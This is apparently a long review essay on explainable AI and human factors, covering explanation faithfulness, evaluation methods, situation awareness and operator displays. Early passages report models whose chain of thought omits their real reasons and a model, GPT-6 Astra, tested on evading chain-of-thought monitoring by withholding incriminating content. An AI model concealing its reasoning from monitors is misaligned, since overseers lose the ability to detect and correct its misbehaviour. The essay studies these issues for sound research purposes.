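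Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility and usefulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them achieve their goal. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they are good at giving plausible reasons for an answer, however they reached it. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news reliability in which a quarter of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for correct labels. A reader could catch such errors by checking the facts, but unfaithful reasons are harder to catch because every statement in them may be true.

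In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Afroogh and colleagues take this work as evidence that a model's chain of thought often doesn't show how it reached its answer.

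A chain of thought is still more than an explanation made up afterwards, because the model can use earlier steps when it writes later ones. Developers therefore monitor these texts for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of what it can do, not of how often it misleads people in ordinary use. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

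Astra also uses a looped design, which repeatedly passes information through the same layers of the network, so the model can do more of its work without writing it down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about the readability of Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent it set. They feared that other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

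Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the faithfulness of a chain of thought, and part of Sun's thesis tests whether the existing measures are reliable. Until those measures are reliable, an operator can treat a system's written reasons as claims to check against the chart or the instruments, but not as a record of how it reached its answer.

Another line of research, mechanistic interpretability, studies a network's internal representations. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, then alter a pattern and see how the output changes. This can provide better evidence of what a model computes than the model's own written explanation. It is mainly useful to developers, who can use it to find a fault and retrain the model. The results concern parts of the network that an operator cannot see or adjust during work. A radiologist, for example, would need someone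 to translate them into a statement about the case in front of her, such as a warning that the model's output depends on a marker on the X-ray film.

### The proposal to move beyond explainable AI

In February 2026, Afroogh and colleagues, nearly 50 researchers from universities and technology companies, argued that the field should stop trying to explain opaque models to end users. They proposed that domain experts test and certify what AI systems produce, and that model analysis remain a tool for developers. They compared this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which patients have used safely for decades although scientists do not fully understand how it works.

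Part of their case is a logical argument about proxy models, the simpler models that stand in for an opaque one. If a proxy matches the original completely, the original was never opaque and nobody needed the proxy. If the match is incomplete, someone needs a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on without end. The second half of this argument does not follow, because a developer can measure how often the proxy and the original agree on fresh cases without a third model. The sepsis values are also incomplete, since they don't show the interaction between heart rate and lactate, but they describe the model's outputs exactly.

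Afroogh and colleagues also say the field makes five false assumptions. One is that AI systems reason much as people do. Written explanations may encourage users to believe this, but LIME and SHAP require only that a model's output depends on its input. Two others are that people and machines both form knowledge mainly through computation, and that an AI system can produce reliable knowledge without ongoing expert help. A developer can calculate SHAP values without believing either of these.

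The remaining two assumptions are that explaining how a model works is necessary or beneficial for trust, and that explanations help users calibrate their trust. Afroogh and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people rely more on wrong answers. This is a serious objection to using explanations as reassurance, although the results of DARPA's programme had suggested the opposite. Afroogh and colleagues also overstate the evidence on faithfulness. After describing the randomisation tests, they conclude that XAI methods give the same explanations whatever the model, but the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed those tests.

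The critique's more convincing argument is that these methods explain the model, not the world. A model may use a feature unrelated to the outcome to correct another feature that is related to it. Suppose a skin sensor reads high in a warm room. A sepsis model could use the room's temperature to correct the reading, and a faithful attribution would then give room temperature a large value. A nurse might conclude that warm rooms are a sign of sepsis. A more faithful method would not prevent this mistake, because the attribution was already faithful.

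Some of the evidence that Afroogh and colleagues cite supports improving explanations rather than abandoning them. In a review of 34 XAI systems published between 2019 and 2021, Robert Hoffman found that interactive systems, which adapt to the user, were the most helpful for making sense of the AI but also the least common. Afroogh and colleagues reply that interaction cannot repair an unfaithful explanation, and that experts who approved one would be endorsing misinformation. This is true of unfaithful explanations, but they have not shown that every partial explanation is unfaithful.

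The certification they propose instead can establish how often a model is right for patients like those in the test, as a trial does for a drug. But a nurse also has to recognise the patient for whom the model is wrong. If the hospital asks her to verify each score before acting on it, she needs time, evidence and the skill to judge the case independently. Bainbridge found that operators of automated plants often lacked all three.

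## How the aims and tests of the two fields differ

A human factors researcher would ask whether a nurse can check a model's sepsis score while doing the rest of her job. XAI researchers more often ask whether the explanation shown with the score describes the model correctly. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. The table shows the usual practice in each field, though some researchers in both fields work differently.

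| | Explainable AI | Human factors |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | Developers, auditors and people affected by a decision, such as patients or loan applicants | Trained operators |
| What it studies | A model's output and the explanation of it | People and machines doing a job together |
| When people use the information | Usually afterwards, for example while debugging, auditing or appealing | During the work, often within seconds or minutes |
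| What counts as success | The explanation matches the model, or people understand it or like it | Operators do the job safely, including when the automation fails |
| How researchers test it | Calculations on data sets, and short tasks that often use students or online participants | Task analysis, and simulator trials with trained participants |

A developer looking for a fault can study an explanation for hours and run the model again. The executives Mueller and colleagues mention, who must approve a system and justify its results to shareholders and regulators, also have time to read an explanation. An operator usually has to use it while doing another task.

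In October 2019, a National Academies board held a panel with researchers from both fields at the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's meeting in Seattle. The introductory slides, the National Academies' *Explainable AI, System Transparency, and Human Machine Teaming*, gave the human factors view that the joint performance of people and machines matters, and that nobody can judge an AI system by how it performs on its own. Suppose a sepsis alarm catches 80 of 100 cases by itself. If nurses dismiss 10 of its correct alarms and find 5 of the cases it missed, the ward catches 75, fewer than the alarm alone. With a better display but an equally accurate model, they might dismiss only 2 and find 8, for a total of 86.

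### Three kinds of evaluation in explainable AI

The computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim set out the standard classification of XAI tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers largely relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it", and divided more rigorous tests into three kinds. Functionally grounded tests use no people, human-grounded tests give people simplified tasks, and application-grounded tests give real tasks to the intended users.

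The sepsis alarm might display a risk of 60%, with SHAP values of 30 points for lactate and 20 for heart rate. A functionally grounded test could then hide one reading at a time. If the risk falls to 20% without lactate and to 30% without heart rate, the drops are 40 and 30 points. Their order matches that of the SHAP values, so the explanation passes. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) lists many other tests of this kind. Researchers can change the heart rate slightly and check that the explanation barely changes, or try the method on a readable model whose reasoning they already know. They can also count the features in an explanation, on the assumption that shorter ones are easier to understand.

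Such tests are cheap and repeatable, and they can expose faults that no nurse would notice. But counting features measures how easy an explanation is to understand only if people find shorter explanations easier. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore thought these tests most appropriate once experiments with people had validated that type of model or explanation. They also accepted such tests for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

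In a human-grounded test, students might see a patient's readings and the explanation, then predict whether the alarm will sound. This task is called forward simulation, and the right answer is whatever the model does, even if the model is wrong about the patient. Participants might also say which change in the readings would silence the alarm, or choose the better of two explanations. Researchers learn more from forward simulation than from a stated preference, but it doesn't test whether participants can recognise a false alarm. A student who has learned that high lactate triggers the alarm will correctly predict that it sounds for a patient whose lactate is high after a seizure, but she may not realise that the patient doesn't have sepsis.

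An application-grounded test would give the alarm to nurses and measure whether the explanations help them find more of its errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted to compare the program's explanations with ones written by people. This comes close to human factors practice. They also hypothesized that the right explanation depends on the user's expertise and available time, but left this for others to test.

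Some XAI researchers distrust tests with people. Nauta and colleagues report the argument that people favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so user studies can give lower scores to methods that describe the model more accurately. A nurse might reject an explanation that mentions room temperature, even if it is faithful to the model. She also cannot tell whether an odd explanation reflects a fault in the model or in the explanation method. This is a good argument against asking nurses to rate explanations, but a weaker one against measuring whether they catch wrong alarms, because an odd but faithful explanation could make a nurse suspicious of the alarm.

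### Simulators, rare failures and workload

Human factors researchers would usually begin with a task analysis, in which they watch nurses at work, interview them, and break the job into steps, noting what information each step requires. They might learn that the alarm tends to sound while the nurse is preparing another patient's medication, and that only a doctor can order antibiotics. The nurse's immediate decision is then whether to interrupt the doctor, and a list of SHAP values may not help much with that.

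The researchers could next ask trained nurses to work a simulated shift with several patients and the usual interruptions. Most of the alarms would be correct. At some point the alarm would stay silent while a patient deteriorated, or sound because of a faulty reading, and the researchers would record whether and how quickly each nurse noticed.

Human factors researchers have to plant automation failures in their experiments because real ones are rare. If an alarm is wrong in one case out of 200, a nurse who handles 50 cases has a 78% chance of never seeing an error ($0.995^{50}\approx 0.78$). Planting many failures is also a problem, because nurses who have just caught one will check more carefully than they would on the ward. Only the first failure is a real surprise, so a long and expensive session may yield one useful observation per nurse.

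Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), from 1988, measures what participants know at the moment a simulation is stopped. The researcher freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions covering the three levels of situation awareness, such as what the last blood pressure in bed 4 was, which patient is getting worse and who will need a doctor within the hour. The researcher scores the answers against the simulator's record and the scripted course of each patient's illness. This avoids people's own ratings of their awareness, which Endsley found unreliable. One objection is that SAGAT also tests memory. A competent nurse may know where to find bed 4's blood pressure without having memorised it, so some researchers leave the displays visible and time the answers instead.

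For workload, many researchers use the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Participants rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they did. They also compare the items in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Six items make 15 pairs, so the overall score is

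$$W=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6}w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rating for item $i$ and $w_i$ is the number of times the participant chose it. A single score for a whole shift can hide a short surge in workload when the alarm fails, which is when Bainbridge expected operators to struggle. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting ratings at several points, or by giving the nurse a small extra task and seeing when her responses slow down.

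The SHAP display could pass every functionally grounded test and still do badly in this trial, for example because nurses spent longer at the screen and reached the patient later. And if every alarm in the trial were correct, a display that merely persuaded nurses to act quickly would look like a success.

### How seldom researchers test explanations with people

The lowest estimate of how often XAI researchers test explanations with people comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people scored each of the 253 papers.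 They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 109 included no evaluation with people and 128 did. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Suh had expected 30% or 40%.

The true share is probably higher than 0.7%. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers that passed their second search, whose terms did not include "user study", so they could have missed papers that described their experiments in those words. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Other researchers have found more such papers. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) counts 84 from 2021 alone, up from 6 in 2018.

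The share also depends on which papers are counted. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced a new XAI method at one of twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these 312 papers, 22% included a user study, while a third offered only examples that looked convincing. Suh and colleagues counted a much broader set, including work that uses explanations for scientific discovery, which they accept may not need a user study. Tests with the intended users are rare even among Nauta's papers. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, which is about 5% of all 312 papers.

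Many of the studies that do involve people are weak. Among Suh's 128 papers, 13 did not report how many participants they had, and some others had only two or three experts. Many recruited college students, and many asked little more than whether people thought the explanation was explainable. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies did not compare explanations with a baseline or with placebo explanations. A placebo explanation, such as "the alarm sounded because the patient's readings indicated a risk", has the form of a reason but no useful content. If nurses do just as well with the placebo, the content of the real explanation makes no difference.

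There is also little evidence from safety-critical work. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, looked for studies in which the intended users worked with a specific AI system. Their search returned 481 articles, of which 13 qualified, eight of them from healthcare. The studies had between 4 and 129 participants, about 35 on average, and most relied on questionnaires, interviews or observation. None of the systems had yet been proven in everyday operation.

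The 13 articles also had no shared terminology. Six used no term for what happened between the person and the system, while others used "interaction", "collaboration", "handovers" or "mixed initiative hand-offs". Inconsistent terms make relevant work hard to find. Bach and colleagues searched for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so their review could have missed studies that mentioned only automation.

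*Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tries to connect the vocabularies of computer science and psychology. It defines explainability as what the machine displays, interpretability as how the user processes it, and understanding as the resulting mental model. By these definitions, a deletion test measures only explainability, while forward simulation measures part of the user's understanding.

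### Clancey's argument for designing the whole work system

Clancey, who had helped build MYCIN's explanations, argued on the 2019 panel that explanation is "not just a module" that developers can add to a finished system, because what counts as an explainable model depends on what the user is doing. Someone controlling a process may have to decide within seconds, while a planner may be able to question the program for weeks. Other people's roles and the setting also affect which explanations are useful. He said DARPA's programme had not considered this in its first, exploratory phase.

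Clancey's alternative was to discover what people need to understand by trying out prototypes in the workplace, a method he had called "Empirical Requirements Analysis" at NASA. His group there also used a program called Brahms to simulate whole work systems, including what both people and machines actually do. One simulation modelled pilots dealing with a collision avoidance system and air traffic controllers at the same time.

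Doshi-Velez and Kim gave collision avoidance as an example of a system that needs no explanation, because it computes its output without human intervention and engineers have tested it thoroughly. But pilots have to fly the manoeuvre it recommends, and a controller may be giving them a different instruction. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend while their collision avoidance system was advising a climb. A clear rule about which instruction took priority would probably have helped that crew more than a display of the system's reasons. Researchers could discover the need for such a rule by using Clancey's approach, but not by testing the explanation alone.

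He also criticised human factors research for concentrating on failures during operations, because he thought the most important failures were happening earlier, in research and development. He said an explanation module would not have prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Simkute's *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024) supports part of his case. She studied scientists and software developers and concluded that experts need training and continuing contact with developers before explanations can help them.

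Clancey argued from experience, and his talk did not compare explanations designed his way with explanations added later. His approach is also hard to apply to general-purpose tools. The developers of SHAP could not have studied every workplace where someone might use it, so the hospital or the alarm's manufacturer would have to do that work.

### What human factors experiments leave out

Human factors researchers often simulate the AI instead of using a real model. For the sepsis trial, a researcher might write a script in which the display reads "lactate has doubled since 6 a.m., but the heart rate sensor may be loose". She knows these are the reasons for the alarm because she wrote them. If nurses perform better with the display, she has shown that accurate, relevant reasons help, but not that any program could extract such reasons from a neural network. For example, SHAP could give lactate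 a large value, but it would not report a loose sensor.

A script lets the researcher present the same failure to every nurse at the same moment, which makes the results easier to compare. But it includes only the failures she thought of. A real model may fail in ways that nobody would have scripted, and those errors may be easier or harder to spot than the scripted ones.

Simulator time and trained staff are expensive, so samples are often small. Suppose 12 of 20 nurses notice the planted failure when given the explanation, and 8 of another 20 notice it without the explanation. Even if the explanation had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. DARPA's programme had far more participants and could detect much smaller effects, but most of those participants had no professional stake in the task.

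Researchers could combine the two approaches by running a real model on old patient records and building the simulated shift around mistakes it made. They could check whether its explanations were faithful before any nurse saw them. If the nurses still missed the mistakes, the researchers could look for the cause in the content or timing of the display, or in the nurses' other work.

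## Deciding what an explanation should tell an operator

Suppose an officer on the bridge is supervising an automated ship. A ferry is crossing from the right, and the ship turns right. The officer expected it to slow down, so she asks why it turned. A list of SHAP values for the radar inputs could be faithful to the model and still not tell her why the ship turned instead of slowing down.

### What people want when they ask why

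*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to describe how people explain things to each other. People mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them, and Miller calls the outcome they expected the foil. If a ship's officer expected the system to slow down for a ferry but it made a large turn, her foil is slowing down. A good answer tells her why the system chose the turn over the foil, such as "Because the ferry's crew can see a large turn more easily than a gradual loss of speed." "Because a ferry is crossing" is a poor answer, since the ferry would be just as good a reason to slow down.

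The same action can prompt different contrasts. The officer might ask why the ship turned rather than slowed, why it gave way to the ferry but not to a tanker, or why it is turning now when it held its course five minutes ago. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who distinguished these types of contrast, deny that every why-question has a hidden foil. Someone who is merely curious may want the whole chain of causes. An operator who has just been surprised probably has a foil in mind, though the program may have to infer it.

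People also expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and Miller found that causes satisfy them more than statistics do. They explain things in conversation, adjusting what they say to what they think the listener already believes.

These findings are about everyday explanation, and some carry risks for an operator. If the ship's program estimated the ferry's speed from a poor radar signal and leaves this out for brevity, the officer loses the detail that would have made her check the speed. She may also need a probability to decide how far to rely on the system, even if it doesn't satisfy her as a reason. Miller notes that a less likely but more convincing explanation could serve a designer who wants to win trust. That explanation would be worse for an officer who has to catch the system's errors.

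Asking an operator whether she understood an explanation is not a good test, because people overrate their understanding of how things work. In a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people rated how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Explanations of AI may also lead people to overrate their understanding. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites experiments in which most participants did not engage with the explanations, while those who did seemed to think they understood them and became overconfident.

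Robert Hoffman and his co-authors argue in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023) that all explanation involves self-explanation. Users combine what the program displays with what they already believe, and revise their mental models as they see more cases. A designer should therefore give them material to reason with, including examples of the system failing. Explaining why the system did one thing rather than another may help only users who already know what it normally does. An officer on her first voyage with the ship might need to watch several ordinary turns before an answer to "why not slow down?" is useful to her.

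### SAFE-AI's three levels

In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) propose choosing the content of an explanation by applying Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the AI system itself. Level 1 covers what the system did or is doing, level 2 covers why, and level 3 covers what it will do next or would do under other conditions. The table applies the levels to the ship.

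| Level | What the officer needs to know | Question to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What | The ship has turned from 090° to 130° and kept its speed at 12 knots. It is tracking a ferry to starboard. | What heading is the ship steering? |
| 2. Why | On the old course the ship would have passed 0.2 nautical miles from the ferry, and its minimum is 1 mile. The ferry is to starboard, so the ship must give way. A turn is easier to see than a loss of speed. | Why didn't the ship hold its course? |
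| 3. What next, or what if | The ship will pass 1.2 miles from the ferry and return to 090° in about 10 minutes. If the ferry slowed to 10 knots now, the gap would shrink to 0.9 miles and the ship would turn further. | What will the ship do if the ferry slows to 10 knots? |

At level 1, somebody has to decide which inputs and outputs the officer sees, because a complex system may have hundreds. Most XAI methods, including LIME and saliency maps, work at level 2. Level 3 includes forward questions, such as what happens if the ferry slows, and backward ones, such as how much it would have to slow before the ship turned again. An officer who knew the minimum distance and both speeds could in principle work out the answers herself, but Sanneman and Shah recommend displaying them when the calculation is too hard or too slow to do during work.

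They recommend using Endsley's goal-directed task analysis to select the information. The analyst identifies a person's goals, breaks them into sub-goals, lists the decisions each sub-goal requires, and writes down what the person must know at each level to make those decisions. The officer's goal is to bring the ship safely to port, one sub-goal is to avoid the ferry, and the decision is whether to let the turn continue or take over. For that decision, she needs the predicted passing distance, not the weight that a neural network gave to each radar pixel. An engineer on the same ship might only need to know whether the manoeuvre will change the load on the engines.

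The researchers can also build a test from the analysis, using Endsley's SAGAT on a simulated voyage with questions like those in the table. In Sanneman and Shah's own example, an engineer supervising a planetary rover has to state its battery level, the power it needs to reach the next site, and whether it can get there and still do its scientific task. The earlier SAT model also used the levels of situation awareness, but started from what the machine could report rather than what each person needs to know.

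An officer could answer every question in the table about what the ship is doing, why, and what it will do next, and still not know that it is steering towards a fishing boat the system has missed. Sanneman and Shah accept that awareness of the AI is only part of a person's situation awareness, so researchers also need to ask officers about the sea around the ship.

### Novices and experts in Minecraft

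A display that improves situation awareness may still slow people down. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied awareness and performance in separate experiments in the video game Minecraft. A person and a software teammate, the "cobot", worked together on a four-level house made from 89 objects. The cobot gathered materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build. The cobot chose its actions using small decision trees the researchers wrote by hand, so the explanations could show its actual rules.

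In the first experiment, 48 people watched three episodes of about ten minutes each. One episode had no explanation, another had a short phrase about the cobot's current decision, and the third showed the cobot's decision trees with the active branches highlighted. The researchers interrupted each episode every two minutes to ask SAGAT-style questions. Neither explanation significantly improved people's knowledge of the current state of the game, which they could already see on the screen. Both improved their understanding of the cobot's decisions. Only the trees significantly improved their ability to predict its behaviour.

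In the second experiment, 30 people aged 18 to 23 built the house with the cobot three times, once under each condition. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. The researchers had also timed each person building alone, and the times fell into two clusters, which they labeled experts (17 people) and novices (13 people). Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the trees. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without them. Half of the participants also saw what the cobot inferred about their own actions, and experts were slower with this extra information.

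Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already anticipate a helpful cobot well enough, so reading about it took more time than it saved. This fits Hoffman and colleagues' view that expert users can prefer less detail. But the evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, but the researchers did not report a significant difference in those ratings. The groups were also small, and the researchers defined them after seeing the data.

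Participants rated the cobot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed the trees, although the trees did not help them finish sooner. A designer who wanted speed and relied on these ratings would have chosen the wrong display. But the study measured performance only by speed, and participants did not have to catch the cobot making a dangerous mistake. A ship's officer might reasonably accept slower routine work for a better chance of noticing the missed fishing boat.

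### The tradeoff between understanding and workload

More information can help an operator understand a system, but it also takes effort to read. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, found that earlier studies disagreed about workload. Some reported that explanations raised it, others that they lowered it, and others that they made little difference.

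In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), average workload fell from 51.5 to 45.7 out of 100 for seven junior clinicians when they used the AI system, and from 44.4 to 38.4 for nine senior ones. Only the juniors' result was statistically significant, but the two reductions were almost the same size, so the study doesn't establish that juniors benefited more. The senior clinicians did use the system differently, spending extra time checking its reasoning against their own.

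Sanneman and colleagues tried to put the tradeoff into mathematics. They generated simplified explanations with a method called the information bottleneck, which looks for the explanation $Z$ that maximises

$$I(Y;Z)-\beta\,I(X;Z)$$

Here $X$ is the full detail and $Y$ is what the person needs to know. The first term is how many bits of information the explanation gives about $Y$. In the second term, $I(X;Z)$ is how many bits of detail the explanation keeps, which the researchers call its complexity. A larger $\beta$ penalizes detail more heavily.

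In one of their experiments, $X$ was a square's position in a grid of 25 squares, and $Y$ was its value to a software agent, between −1 and +1. The explanation was a coloured map that grouped squares into regions. A map with one region has a complexity of zero bits, two nearly equal regions give about one bit, and eight give about three. The map's distortion is the average squared error when someone reads a square's value from its region. If squares worth 1.0 and 0.6 share a region marked 0.8, each reading is off by 0.2 and the distortion is 0.04.

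The researchers analysed data from 45 of the 51 people who took part online. Participants ranked features of the grid by importance, planned the most valuable route across it, and rated their workload. On a grid with randomly placed values, rankings and routes got worse as distortion rose (correlations of −0.83 and −0.68), and workload rose with complexity (0.53). On a grid whose values fell steadily with distance from the best square, the correlation between complexity and workload was 0.23 and not statistically significant, though it was significant when the researchers combined the two grids. In a second experiment, which used colours instead of positions, distortion did not significantly predict how well people planned their routes.

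Some maps had the same complexity as others but much more distortion, because they grouped the squares into vertical strips that had little to do with the squares' values. A designer can therefore sometimes improve understanding without adding detail by choosing groups that suit the decision. On the ship, "crossing from starboard, we give way" could replace a table of the ferry's recent positions.

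The participants had no time limit and no other task, so the experiment could not show how much explanation an officer can absorb while answering the radio. Sanneman and Shah advise designers to limit both the amount of information in each explanation and the number of explanations in a given period. Ten short messages in a minute could overload an officer even if each one is easy to read.

### Evidence for and against the operator's own ideas

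Miller (2023) argued that a recommendation with an explanation is often the wrong kind of help. The system recommends one answer and gives reasons for it, which can fix the user's attention on that answer. Even a contrastive explanation gives reasons for choosing the recommended option over another, but little information about why the other might be right.

He proposed "evaluative AI", in which the person suggests a hypothesis and the system gives evidence for and against it. The system may rule out unlikely options, but it does not have to make a recommendation. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories, and the system narrows them to three. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as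 evidence against. She can then check the evidence for and against melanoma.

Miller supports the proposal with research on how experts decide. In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, the best decisions came from those who quickly chose an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see a recommendation. The proposal goes further because the system can help with options it would not have recommended.

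One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence, which compares how likely an observation $e$ is if hypothesis $h$ is true with how likely it is if $h$ is false:

$$\mathrm{WoE}(h:e)=\log_2\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \neg h)}$$

Suppose bleeding occurs in 60% of basal cell carcinomas and 15% of other lesions. The ratio is 4, so bleeding has a weight of +2, the ratio's base-2 logarithm. If itching occurs in 20% of these carcinomas and 40% of other lesions, its weight is −1. If the two signs are independent within each group, their weights add up to +1, which doubles the odds of the diagnosis. Separate weights show the doctor that bleeding supports the diagnosis and itching counts against it, while a single score would show only the total. The weights are only as accurate as the model's probabilities, and a program that narrows seven options to three may remove the right one.

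The main practical objection to Miller's approach is that it takes time. He says it suits infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person has time to explore, and he doubts that it will reduce mental effort. The ship's officer has about 11 minutes before the ferry would be at its closest, so she could compare turning with slowing down. A pilot with seconds to avoid another aircraft needs an instruction. It is also unclear how the approach would work when the system has already acted, since the operator then has to judge an action rather than choose among hypotheses. Miller adds that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too.

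Early tests of the approach had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments that compared it with a recommendation plus explanation, and with an explanation alone. People who received evidence for and against made more accurate decisions than those who received recommendations, and followed wrong advice less often, but were slightly more likely to reject good advice. They also took no longer to decide, according to a summary in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024). That paper's own experiment found no significant improvement in decisions and little engagement with the evidence, as Miller had feared. Other researchers built a version of his skin cancer tool as a demonstration, described in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), but did not test whether doctors diagnose better with it.

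### Varying the question and the form separately

Research on explanation lets automation researchers describe a display more precisely than as giving "more information" or "less information". They can specify which question it answers (what, why, why not, what next or what if) and what form the answer takes, such as a sentence, a diagram, a list of weights or evidence on both sides. If an experiment changes both at once, researchers can't tell which one mattered. In the Minecraft study, the decision trees contained more information than the short phrase and were also diagrams, so the novices may have done worse with them because there was too much to learn or because the diagrams were slow to read.

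A simulator study of the ship could separate these causes. One group of officers would read "turning to pass behind the ferry" and another would see the same message as a line on the chart. Two more groups would also learn what the ship would do if the ferry slowed, one in words and one on the chart. If both groups with the extra information were slower, the researchers could suspect the amount of content. If only the group reading it was slower, the form would be the more likely cause. The researchers could also include a fishing boat that the ship fails to detect in every voyage, to test whether the slower officers were better at noticing it.

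## Showing operators what automation is doing as it works

The ship's officer had to ask why her ship had turned. She might not have needed to if a display had shown her the ferry, the planned turn and the reason for it before the ship changed course. Showing operators this kind of information is called display transparency. Much of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which people supervise uninhabited vehicles, such as drones and robot boats.

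### What people mean by transparency

"Transparency" can also mean openness, such as when a company publishes a system's code, training data or test results. This helps auditors and regulators, but the officer could have all of this material and still not know where the ship is about to go.

Computer scientists often call a model transparent if people can read it, as they can read a short decision tree. A readable model makes it easier to show operators the system's actual reasons for a decision. But the tree alone does not show which branch the system has just taken, or that its radar has stopped working. A display can also be useful when the model is not readable. If a neural network steers a ship, the display can still show the planned route, although explaining why the network chose it is harder.

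Human factors researchers use "transparency" in two senses, according to van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. The first is "seeing-through" the automation. Someone steering a robot by remote control doesn't notice transparent equipment, because it responds as if she were there herself. The second, display transparency, means "seeing-into" the automation, so designers try to make it more noticeable.

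### Real-time displays and later explanations

In 2022 a National Academies committee divided what an operator needs to know about an AI system into two parts. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability provides the logic or factors behind something the system has already done or recommended. The committee thought that operators in fast-moving situations will base their decisions mostly on the display, while explanations will mainly improve their mental models of the system for later use. For example, a ship's officer might see a planned turn on her chart during the voyage, then learn in port that the automation tends to choose one large turn over several small ones, so she would expect such turns on the next voyage. When operators have more time, the committee thought, explanations may also affect decisions directly.

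Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, drew a similar contrast between explanation and transparency. She described explanations as often backward-looking, separate from the system's outputs, and focused on why the system did something. Transparency, in her account, covers much more than why and belongs in the display the operator already uses.

A reason given before a decision can count as both explanation and transparency. Suppose a planning program recommends a route at 10:00 for a drone that takes off at 10:20, and lists its reasons. The reasons explain a choice the program has already made, but the operator has 20 minutes to consider them before takeoff and has not yet made her own choice. The committee noted that an explanation can come with a recommendation or even before it. Transparent displays also include reasons, so content doesn't distinguish the two either. The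 distinction is most useful as a reminder to ask how long the operator will have to study a reason.

Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, distinguishes transparency from explainability by function instead of time. Transparency discloses information, and explainability clarifies it. A real-time drone display can do both by showing "Fuel 18%" and adding that this is "ten minutes short of what this route needs."

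Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher (not the Tim Miller who proposed evaluative AI), doubts that busy operators can use such displays. According to the National Academies' summary of his 2021 argument, people in demanding military operations will have no attention to spare for evaluating an AI system, so they need the information beforehand, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. His earlier system, Playbook, is an example of how preparation could replace explanation. Operators and software share a set of standard manoeuvres, or "plays". An operator can start a play with a short command, and if she knows the play, she already knows roughly what the vehicles will do.

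Endsley and others draw the opposite conclusion for systems that learn, because the system may have changed since the briefing. A briefing also can't cover a sensor that fails during the mission. Miller's objection still applies to any display that an operator has to study. The committee left for future research the question of which information operators should get before, during and after a mission.

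### One vehicle display at three levels

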